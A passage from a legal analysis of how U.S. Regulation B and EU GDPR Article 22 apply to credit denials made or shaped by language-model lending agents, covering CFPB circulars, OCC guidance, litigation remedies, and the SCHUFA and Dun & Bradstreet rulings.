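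Regulation B's drafters had in mind notices that lenders compose, not reasons that a model generates and an underwriter then edits or passes along. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of how language models underwrite real mortgage applications, treats it as an open policy question whether such reasons must be traceable to factors in the application, and who is accountable when the model belongs to a third party. The creditor is still accountable for the notice when a third party owns the model.

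### The example, and three variations

The lender in the example uses a scoring model and then a judgment, so the rule for combined systems applies. The applicant passed the scoring model but failed the language model's assessment, so the reasons in the notice must be factors from that assessment. Factors that lowered the applicant's score don't belong in the notice, even if they are true.

A lender could make this mistake without noticing, because it may already hold the list of key score factors that goes into the FCRA disclosure. A program that fills the reason field from that list would produce a plausible but unlawful notice for every applicant who passed the credit scoring but was denied in the judgmental review.

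"Insufficient length of credit history" might have come about in that way, but the notice would read the same if it hadn't. If the model copied the phrase from a list of score factors, the reason comes from the part of the process the applicant passed. If the model looked at the credit report and found the history too short, the reason is permissible, because the same factor can count in both parts.

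The score also complicates the judgment because the language model saw it. The model may have counted the 8.1% default estimate against the applicant for being close to the 10% limit. If so, the lender could not write "score too close to our limit", which is hardly better than reporting a failed score. It would have to name the factors behind the score. The comments don't cover a passing score that counts against an applicant, and the nearest rule is the one for gray bands.

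Suppose the lender approved everyone with a score below 6%, denied everyone above 10%, and sent the rest to the agent. The same applicant, at 8.1%, would now fall in the gray band. Under that rule, the reasons must come from both the score and the assessment, perhaps two from each to stay at four, even though the applicant's file and the language model's work on it have not changed. A lender could accidentally create such a band by adding a line to the agent's instructions about taking care with scores above 8%.

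If the score had been 10.6% and the basis for refusal, the lender could cite only the scored factors as reasons. An agent that kept reading and cited the overdrafts would be giving a wrong reason, even if the overdrafts might have worried a loan officer.

Suppose the credit report showed a bankruptcy last year and the lender refuses all such applicants. The notice must name the bankruptcy. If an ordinary program checks for bankruptcies before the language model sees the file, the lender's log shows that the bankruptcy caused the denial. The cause is harder to establish if the agent retrieves the rule from a policy manual, because the model might apply the rule or might refuse for some other reason without reaching it.

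The lender's 45% debt limit isn't automatic, because the policy allows compensating factors and somebody has to judge whether the applicant has any. If the limit had been absolute, the applicant's 50.1% ratio would have required a denial, and the lender could have proved that the reason was "excessive obligations in relation to income" without any dispute over how the model reached its decision. The applicant, however, would have had no chance to offset the debt.

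### What the sample forms protect

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains ten sample forms. Form C-1 is a checklist of 23 reasons plus "other", and form C-3 is a letter for people denied credit because of a score. A lender that makes "proper use" of forms C-1 to C-4 satisfies the duty to state specific reasons. For example, if the applicant's debts really were the reason, the lender can safely describe them as "excessive obligations in relation to income".

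The protection does not cover the choice of reason. If none of the listed reasons is the factor the lender used, ticking the closest one is not enough. The lender has to add its own reasons to the form, or tick "other" and explain. For example, a lender that considers bank references but not finance company references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

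A lender that makes a language model choose from the checklist risks the error the CFPB warns against. Form C-1 has no entry for overdrafts, so a model that refused the applicant because of the two overdrafts might choose "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", which is a more serious charge and may be untrue. The lender should add "recent overdrafts" to the list. "Other" by itself doesn't help the applicant, and *Hidden in the Reasons* raises the question of how examiners should interpret that code when a model assigns it. Form C-3 would also be wrong for this example, because it tells applicants why they "did not score well", and this applicant scored well enough to pass.

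GMAC won at trial partly because its phrase resembled one on the official checklist of the time. The appeals court reversed, and Politz held that a lender loses the checklist's protection when the listed reason is misleading or does not match what the lender relied on. In the Penney case, Limbaugh thought the appeals court had required lenders to quote the official list exactly, and he gave them more room in their phrasing. But Penney had taken its reasons from its own scoring system, and nobody showed that they were false. His decision is therefore about vague reasons and does not help a lender whose agent gave an untrue one.

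### What "accurate" requires

Even if they agree on all of this, lawyers and researchers can disagree about what a lender must know before it calls a reason accurate. One view is that the lender must state factors the agent really considered, and the other is that it must state the factors inside the model that caused the denial.

A good deal of text supports the first view. The general comment refers to factors "actually considered or scored", and the comment on judgmental systems refers to factors "actually reviewed". Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted, which would be an odd exemption if they had to know the mechanism anyway. For scores, the CFPB accepts methods that compare the applicant with different groups of people. These methods can produce different lists of reasons for the same denial, so the CFPB cannot be requiring a single true list.

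How regulators treat human lenders also supports this. The BankersOnline article *ACTION AUDIT* describes loan officers who "know" that a borrower isn't creditworthy and then have to think harder to work out how they know. Reasons found this way are reconstructions, and regulators have never asked for evidence of the loan officer's actual thought process.

The causal view starts from the statute, which requires a notice to give the specific reasons "for the adverse action taken". A reason for an action is ordinarily something that led to it. The comment on scoring requires "the actual reasons for denial" and forbids lenders to omit a principal one. The rule for combined systems also supports this view, because it excludes factors that the lender undoubtedly considered but that belong to a part of the process that did not cause the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating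 Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes from the comments on scoring that the reasons must be faithful to the decision model. The CFPB leaned toward strictness in a 2022 circular, since withdrawn, in which it doubted explanations drawn from "approximate models", according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023).

The phrase "actual reasons" appears in the comment on scoring systems but not in the comment on judgmental systems, which most likely covers credit agents. Fischl v. GMAC partly fills this gap. GMAC used a judgmental system, and the court compared its letter with the factors that had "actually motivated" the refusal. The opinion also quotes a 1983 interpretation in which the Federal Reserve applied the disclosure rules equally to judgmental and scoring systems.

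On balance, the text of the regulation supports the causal view, though not in its most demanding form. A factor isn't a principal reason for a denial just because the model considered it. The model might, for example, have counted a fifteen-year credit history as a strength. The word "principal" implies cause and effect however one reads "accurately". But the regulation doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted, so it can hardly require them to trace a computation through a neural network. The lender has to correctly identify the factors that chiefly led to the denial.

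The two views still differ on honest mistakes. A loan officer might sincerely write "length of employment" when the overdrafts actually led to the denial. If a reason only has to have been considered, the notice is lawful, because the officer did look at the employment record. If the reason has to have caused the denial, the notice is wrong, but hardly anyone could prove it. With a model, the lender or an expert for the applicant may be able to check by running the same file again with a longer credit history and seeing whether the application is still refused. The choice between the two views made little practical difference for loan officers, but it could therefore decide a case about an agent.

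A lender in that position might claim inadvertent error, which Regulation B excuses in some circumstances. The definition covers mechanical, electronic and clerical errors, and a false reason from a language model might count as an electronic one. The lender would have to show that the error was unintentional and that it happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to prevent it. A lender that copied the model's reasons into its notices without ever checking them would have no such procedures.

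## What the CFPB said about complex algorithms and who enforces the duty now

For three years the CFPB told lenders that they had to be able to check the reasons they gave for a model's decisions. It withdrew that advice in May 2025 but left the underlying rules in place. A lender whose agent writes false reasons can therefore still break the law, but it is harder to say who would notice and what the violation would cost the lender.

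### What the CFPB told lenders between 2020 and 2025

In 2020 the CFPB wanted lenders to try machine learning. Its staff wrote in a blog post, *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, that 26 million American adults had no credit record and another 19 million had records with too little information to score. They thought AI might let lenders assess some of these people, and that uncertainty about notices might be discouraging lenders from using it.

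The CFPB staff pointed to flexibility already in the rules. For example, creditors do not have to explain how or why a factor counted, and they can depart from the sample forms. The staff also said they did not know how the methods for choosing principal reasons, which the Federal Reserve wrote in the 1980s, would apply to AI models, or how accurate the newer explanation tools were, particularly for deep learning.

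The staff offered this flexibility for models "where the variables and key reasons are known", which left out lenders that did not know their model's reasons. The CFPB addressed those lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a policy statement dated May 26, 2022, that advises the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The circular states that creditors must still give specific reasons when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately.

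The CFPB reasoned that the notice rules in the act, Regulation B and the official interpretation make no exception for any technology. It concluded that a lender can't excuse a bad notice by claiming that its model is too complicated to understand, and may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving accurate reasons.

In a footnote, the CFPB addressed the programs that some lenders run after a decision to estimate which inputs mattered. It wrote that these programs only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate their results, which "may not be possible" with less interpretable models. The CFPB issued the circular six months before ChatGPT came out and did not discuss language models in it. But a reason that a credit agent writes for its own refusal is also an explanation of uncertain accuracy. By the CFPB's logic, the lender in the example would have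 needed some way to check "insufficient length of credit history" before mailing it.

The CFPB later added a note to its 2020 post, calling the post an incomplete description of the notice requirements. The archived page still refers readers to the 2022 circular, which the CFPB has since withdrawn.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, dated September 19, 2023, was about the checklist of sample reasons. Much of it repeated the official interpretation's warning against ticking the closest reason on the form, but the examples were new. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, the CFPB thought that giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that profession and future income were related. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history"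 would probably be too vague. The lender would likely have to disclose details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods bought.

The CFPB supported this concern with a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs. An agent that reads bank transactions can see the same kind of spending. If it refused the applicant in the example because of the two overdrafts, a notice that cited "bank account history" would have the fault the CFPB described.

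Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted. The CFPB argued that this exemption makes specificity more important, because an applicant who won't be told how a factor relates to repayment at least needs to know exactly what the factor was.

On January 17, 2025, in a special edition of its *Supervisory Highlights*, the CFPB reported on examinations of lenders that used advanced credit scoring models. Its examiners had directed lenders to test and validate the methods they used to identify the principal reasons in their notices. The CFPB had made the same demand in the 2022 footnote. It does not name the lenders in these reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants received wrong reasons.

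### What the withdrawal changed

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists May 12, 2025 as the withdrawal date for both circulars. The CFPB withdrew dozens of other documents that day, including its 2022 opinion on notices to existing customers, its 2021 opinion on matching credit files by name alone, and the circular that had set up the system of circulars. The January 2025 examination findings are not on the list, but they describe particular lenders and never bound anyone else.

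Some writing on compliance is out of date. In April 2026, RiskTemplate (2026), a website about risk documentation, said that the requirements of Circular 2023-03 "still stand". That is mostly true, but the requirements that still stand do so because they are in the act, the regulation or the official interpretation. The circulars never created requirements, and the CFPB wrote in the 2023 one that they do not "impose any legal requirements on external parties".

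| What the CFPB wrote in the circulars | What it rested on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A lender must give specific, principal reasons | The act and Regulation B | In force |
| The reasons must accurately describe the factors considered or scored | The official interpretation | In force |
| Ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough | The official interpretation | In force |
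| A lender may not use a model if it then cannot give accurate reasons | The CFPB's inference from the rules above | Withdrawn, but a court could draw the same inference |
| A lender must be able to validate after-the-fact explanations | A footnote in the 2022 circular | Withdrawn, and Regulation B does not mention validating explanations |
| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | The CFPB's own example | Withdrawn, but the official example about bank references remains |

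The act protects a lender from liability if it follows the official interpretation in good faith, even if the CFPB later changes the interpretation or a court rejects it. The circulars did not give lenders this protection.

The withdrawal probably matters more to examiners than to judges. The CFPB's director had used the circulars to instruct the agency's staff, and those instructions are gone. Judges never had to follow them, and the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A refused applicant can therefore still make the 2022 argument from the text of the act and the regulation, but can't add that the CFPB agrees.

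Advice from outside government has hardly changed. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (April 2026) still described the law as requiring notices that explain the principal reasons specifically and accurately. FinRegLab also discussed how lenders can validate an explanation technique for the setting in which they use it.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB amended Regulation B on April 22, 2026, but did not change the notice rules in section 1002.9. It adopted its November 2025 proposal substantially as written after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) covers three subjects: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups that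 would otherwise struggle to get credit. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* places the changes to discouragement and special purpose credit programs in sections 1002.4 and 1002.8. The rule on discriminatory effects was in section 1002.6.

The new rule may still affect what applicants do with their notices. Regulation B used to recognize disparate impact claims, which challenge neutral-looking policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. It now says that the act does not provide for them. Under the amended rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it with that intention. An applicant who suspects discrimination will therefore usually have to prove intent, and the notice may be their only evidence of the lender's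 thinking. If the stated reason turns out to be false, the applicant's lawyer will want to know why the lender gave it. This is an inference about how people will litigate, and no court has ruled on it under the new rule.

Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a case in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the suit challenges all three changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which published the article, represents the plaintiffs along with the Legal Defense Fund.

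The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair lending consultancies had filed the earlier case in Washington on May 27. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they claim the rule is arbitrary, exceeds the CFPB's authority and was adopted without required procedures. They also argue that it is invalid because of how the acting director was appointed. The rule did not change the notice provisions, so a lender's duty to give reasons should be the same whoever wins.

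### Bank guidance that leaves out credit agents

Bank regulators also care whether a lender understands its models, because a bad model can lose a bank money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) on April 17, 2026. It issued the guidance with the Federal Reserve, which calls its version SR 26-2, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance replaces the agencies' 2011 guidance. The OCC also dropped a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

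The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because, they wrote, the technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". They gave no fuller reason. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) interprets this as a decision that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks still have to face its risks.

The definition of a model also fits language models awkwardly. The OCC and the other agencies define a model as something that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The scoring model in the example qualifies because it estimates an 8.1% chance of default. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, such as calculating a debt-to-income ratio, and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them, such as a program that applies a fixed limit. It also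 excludes the language model because that model is generative. A bank that follows the guidance closely will therefore validate the score, which the applicant passed, but the guidance will not cover the step where the loan was refused.

Even for the scoring model, the guidance is optional. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank for not following it. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly, because regulators wrote it for deterministic statistical models. It objects that they withdrew the old guidance without replacing it, even though examiners will still ask how a bank controls its AI. It adds that the Government Accountability Office had found the 2011 guidance to be a rule in substance,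 which may be why bankers don't expect the word "guidance" to protect them.

The agencies promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. By May, Goodwin was predicting more guidance from the OCC in the title of *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published its framework on November 4, 2026. *Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's Bulletin 2026-54, introduces it as support for examiners who evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence". Following an executive order from earlier that autumn, the framework uses the term for the technologies that federal law had called artificial intelligence, including an ordinary language model that reads pay slips.

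The OCC's framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out, and the OCC lists credit decisions first among the activities it has in mind. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and that the system's technical sophistication matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

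By that standard, an agent that refuses applicants on its own would need more control than one that writes summaries for an underwriter. But this comparison can mislead in lending, because an underwriter who relies on a summary carries its errors into the decision, and a bank that classifies the agent as a drafting tool may not have checked for them.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC holds that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. The CFPB addressed the same difficulty in 2022 and concluded that a lender cannot use a model if it cannot explain the outcome. The OCC suggests that a bank may consider compliance at each stage, from design to retirement.

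Documentation and auditability is one of the framework's sixteen components. The OCC groups it with testing, vendor risk and internal audit as sources of evidence that a bank's controls keep working. Other components cover the material for an audit trail. Under these, according to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document which data and systems an agent can reach, what actions it could take and when a person must review them, and may decide how long to keep prompts, outputs and logs.

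In the example, such records would show that the bank-data tool returned $3,900 and that the language model received the figure, but not that the figure caused the refusal. Regulation B requires some of these records anyway.

The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Banks can still read it to see what an examiner might ask.

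Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the OCC's framework on November 23. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the OCC ignored the risk of AI models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason and left banks to work out the effects on fair lending. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a denial could call its processes credible.

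The OCC argues that AI, with adequate controls, can lower costs, expand access to credit and serve customers faster and more consistently. It sees no need for a separate category of AI risk, because AI changes risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance. It expects to update the framework regularly as the technology changes.

Better Markets has a point about fair lending, but some of its proposed remedies would help more than others. The week before, it had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. Consumers who are refused credit already have a right to reasons, so the guarantee would add little unless somebody also checked whether the reasons were true. It also called for independent audits of lending models, which could provide that check.

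Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, criticized the OCC for inconsistency about whether AI is a separate risk. He seems right that the message is muddled. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning the amount of such risk they will accept. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the governance component, a bank's board and senior managers may establish one. The two statements are compatible, but they give a board little idea of what the OCC would prefer.

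### What a refused applicant can win in court

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets applicants sue for themselves, as Terry Fischl and Sara Higgins did. The withdrawal of the circulars did not affect that right. An applicant who wins can recover actual damages, punitive damages of up to $10,000, and legal costs, including a reasonable attorney's fee. The court can also order the lender to change its practices.

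Actual damages are often small. Suppose the applicant in the example believed the false reason, never sent the pay slips, and borrowed the $12,000 elsewhere at 24% instead of 18%. The extra interest over 36 months comes to about $1,330. To recover it, the applicant would have to show that, if told the true reason, they would have corrected the income figure and got the cheaper loan. Courts have awarded punitive damages without proof of a loss, and the fee award lets a lawyer take a case where the damages are worth less than the lawyer's time.

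A class action is the natural remedy when a model makes the same mistake thousands of times, but the act limits punitive damages for a whole class to $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. If 20,000 people received false reasons, each could get at most $25 in punitive damages. For a lender worth $10 million, the limit is $100,000, or $5 each. The act does not limit actual damages, but they are hard to prove for a whole class because each member would have lost a different amount, or nothing.

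Within the limits, the court considers how often and how persistently the creditor failed, how many people it affected and whether it acted intentionally. A lender that keeps mailing false reasons even though its logs show a pattern of them would look worse on all of these factors than a lender whose loan officer ticked the wrong box once.

Applicants have five years to sue, but a lender generally has to keep a consumer's file for only 25 months. An applicant who learns in the third year that the stated reason was false may find that the lender has lawfully deleted the evidence. Few will find out, because a false reason looks the same on a notice as a true one, whereas Fischl could see that his notice was vague.

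A lawsuit over a missing notice is easier to win. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), which the CFPB quoted in its 2022 circular, a car dealer decided not to send a customer's application to any lender and told her nothing. A federal appeals court held that the dealer had in effect denied her credit and could owe her a notice. A company whose AI agent screens out weak applicants before any lender sees them could face the same argument.

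### Regulators and states

Government agencies can demand the files of everyone a lender refused, which a single applicant usually can't do. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB listed the agencies that share enforcement of consumer finance law. The federal banking agencies have exclusive enforcement authority over banks and credit unions with assets of $10 billion or less, and the CFPB takes the lead for larger ones. The FTC covers many lenders that are not banks, and the Department of Justice can also bring cases.

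This division limits how much the OCC's framework can affect notices. The OCC examines the largest national banks, which are among the most likely to build credit agents, but the CFPB is mainly responsible for overseeing those banks' compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The OCC does not examine online lenders that lack a bank charter.

An examiner can ask a bank to show that its notices match its decisions, even if no one has complained. The findings are normally confidential, so applicants may never learn that their notices were wrong. Small banks may face less pressure. Under its revised enforcement policy, the OCC may act against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response against a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

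State attorneys general can enforce federal consumer finance law as well as their own states' laws. In 2022 the CFPB published a rule interpreting the federal power, and it withdrew that too in May 2025. The power survives because it comes from an act of Congress, but lenders can now dispute its extent without the CFPB's interpretation against them. That dispute doesn't arise when attorneys general enforce state law. Twenty-one attorneys general opposed the changes to Regulation B, and on the day the CFPB published them, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful in the state, as Greenberg Traurig noted.

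Massachusetts has brought a case involving both a lending algorithm and adverse action notices. On July 10, 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. She alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. A separate rule automatically refused applicants without at least a green card.

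She also alleged that Earnest's adverse action notices did not give applicants the specific and accurate reasons for their denials. Regulation B requires those reasons, and she did not need the CFPB's circulars to enforce that requirement.

Earnest agreed to set up written controls on its use of AI, test its models for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. No court ruled on the allegations. Earnest used statistical models and human underwriters, not an agent built around a language model, so the settlement does not establish how much checking would satisfy a state that questioned an agent's reasons.

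## What Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person refused by an automated system

Regulation B lets a lender refuse credit by any method as long as it gives its reasons, but the GDPR also restricts the method. Under Article 22, a company generally may not let a computer alone make a decision as serious as refusing a loan. If an exception allows this, the person can get an explanation, ask for a human to step in, and contest the result. These rights belong to individuals, so a company refused a business loan does not have them.

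Suppose the applicant in the example lives in the EU and applies to a lender there, with the same figures in euros.

### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A loan refusal easily meets the condition about effects. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Lenders are more likely to argue about the word "solely", because many have an employee somewhere in the process, and about which step counts as the decision.

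In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, treated Article 22 as a ban on such decisions that applies whether or not anyone complains. The article's wording, a right "not to be subject to" them, sounds like something a person has to claim, but the court rejected that reading.

### When a lender may automate a refusal

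A lender can rely on one of three exceptions. They apply when the automated decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented.

The contract exception seems to fit lending, but it applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. A lender could hire an underwriter to read the file, so it has to explain why it needed a computer to decide alone. It might argue that it could not otherwise answer thousands of online applications quickly. Consent is also difficult to rely on, because it must be freely given, and an applicant who has no other way to apply has little choice.

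A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If national law authorizes the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards, which the CJEU held include at least the same rights. In the example, the applicant could send in pay slips and ask an employee to recheck the income figure. Regulation B gives American applicants no such right, so a lender that has sent an accurate notice can ignore the pay slips.

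Article 22 also restricts the use of sensitive information, such as health data. A lender may not base an automated decision on it unless the person explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases the lender needs suitable safeguards. If the three-month gap in employment was due to an illness, the applicant's letter probably contains health data.

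A scorecard has no field for illness, but a language model reads the applicant's whole letter, and the lender would struggle to show that a sentence about illness played no part in the refusal. The lender could remove the sentence before the model reads the file, but that would leave an unexplained gap in employment, which could hurt the applicant.

### A credit score that counted as the decision

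SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay and supplies them to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

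The regional data protection authority sided with SCHUFA. OQ challenged that decision in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges thought the word broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced the score automatically. The score significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

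The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it. The duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

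An agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the exceptions to keep producing scores that lenders use in this way. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

### Which of an agent's steps is the decision

A credit agent's tools and models use one another's outputs, so a refusal can rest on several of them. After SCHUFA, a lender should check whether the refusal depended strongly on each one.

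The applicant in the example had a passing score, so the refusal does not seem to have depended on it. If the applicant had failed, and the lender refused everyone who failed, the score would have been the decision, even if a language model took several more steps before recording it. Here, the clearest candidate for the decision is the language model's conclusion, because nothing after it could have changed the outcome.

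The income figure might also count as a decision under Article 22. Suppose the lender's records show that the agent refuses 95% of applicants whose bank deposits put them above the 45% debt limit, and 10% of everyone else. If an outside vendor supplied the figure, the figure's role would look much like that of SCHUFA's score.

A vendor that only passes on bank records has a good defense, since it evaluates nobody. But a vendor that decides which deposits count as wages and reports a "reliable" monthly income is assessing the person's economic situation, which falls under the GDPR's definition of profiling. It could still argue that the CJEU ruled on a probability of repayment, and that an income figure predicts nothing. The judges said a "decision" could include many kinds of acts, so their reasoning seems broad enough to cover the figure, but the judgment doesn't settle the point.

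A vendor whose agent returns "approve" or "decline" is in a weaker position. If its customers follow the recommendation almost every time, the recommendation is hard to distinguish from SCHUFA's score, and the vendor would need its own exception. The vendor has no contract with the applicant, but Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller" (a company that determines why and how to use personal data), so the vendor could argue that the lender's contract is enough.

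Whether Article 22 covers a vendor's output depends on how each lender uses it. The same income report might be a decision at a lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low figure, but background information at a lender that weighs it against ten other things. A vendor that doesn't know its customers' refusal rates can't be sure which rules apply to it. One application can also involve more than one automated decision, such as the vendor's and then the lender's, and each company then owes an explanation of its own part.

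### How much a human reviewer has to do

Article 22 does not apply if an employee really takes part in the credit decision. If nobody does, the applicant can ask for human intervention afterward. This gives lenders a reason to put an employee at the end of the process, and an applicant whose file an underwriter only skimmed could have fewer rights than one whose application was decided with no human involvement.

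In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities tried to stop lenders from avoiding Article 22 through token human review. A reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it does not count.

François Biltgen (2024), a judge at the CJEU, cited those guidelines in a speech on automated decision-making, along with a 2006 judgment against Spain. Spanish officials had refused entry to two Algerian men married to EU citizens because a shared European database listed them for refusal. The court found this unlawful because the officials had not checked whether the men posed a genuine threat. The case was about free movement, not data protection, but it involved the same failing of acting on a computer entry without checking the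 reasons for it.

In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated the credit score itself as the decision, so it did not ask how carefully bank employees had considered OQ's application. By that reasoning, an underwriter's review at the end of the process does not take an earlier automated output outside Article 22 if that output nearly always determines the result.

A lender that runs its own agent could argue that only the quality of its underwriter's review matters. In SCHUFA, the judges stressed that three parties were involved and that neither company could or would explain the score, whereas this lender has all the information and can explain the decision itself. I think the argument has some force, but it would not help a lender whose underwriter sees one line recommending denial and clicks to accept, because that review fails the 2018 guidelines regardless of SCHUFA.

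Cases between full automation and meaningful human review are harder to judge. An underwriter who confirms 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, hardly enough to read pay slips, bank records and a letter. A low rate of changed decisions is weaker evidence of superficial review, because the underwriter may be inattentive or the agent may usually be right. A lender could find out which by planting errors in test files, such as an income figure taken after tax, and counting how many its underwriters catch.

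In the example, an underwriter doing a real review would probably compare the €3,900 in deposits with the €4,600 on the form and ask why they differ. An underwriter who accepts the 50.1% ratio and considers only whether the overdrafts are serious has used some judgment, but may have left the decisive step to the agent.

### What an explanation must contain

Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask a company whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if it does, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. The company normally has a month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide similar information without being asked, when it collects the data from them or obtains it from someone else.

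Scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71, and a recital does not create a right by itself. The CJEU largely settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which found the right in Article 15(1)(h).

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. According to a CJEU press release, the operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had made the assessment, and it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information it sent her showed very good credit standing.

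An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not given CK meaningful information, but the Vienna authority enforcing the ruling decided she had been told enough. She went to court again. The Vienna judges suspected the company's account was untrue and asked the CJEU what an explanation had to include and whether CK was entitled to enough information to check it.

The CJEU answered that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's personal data to reach the result. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and a company must give one even if the process is complex. The CJEU's interpretation binds courts across the EU, unlike the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular, which took a similar position.

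The word "actually" matters for credit agents because an account of a procedure the lender didn't follow does not meet the standard, however well written it is. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one that led to the refusal.

Sending CK the algorithm would not have been enough. The judges reasoned that people need an explanation so that they can state their view and contest the decision, which they can't do with a complex formula they don't understand. A detailed description of every step fails for the same reason. An agent's log may list dozens of tool calls, retrieved policy passages and pages of generated text, so mailing all of it to a refused applicant would explain very little. The lender still needs the log to write a short, accurate explanation.

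The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. To give one honestly, a lender has to know what its system would have done with the changed data, which it can check by replaying the decision.

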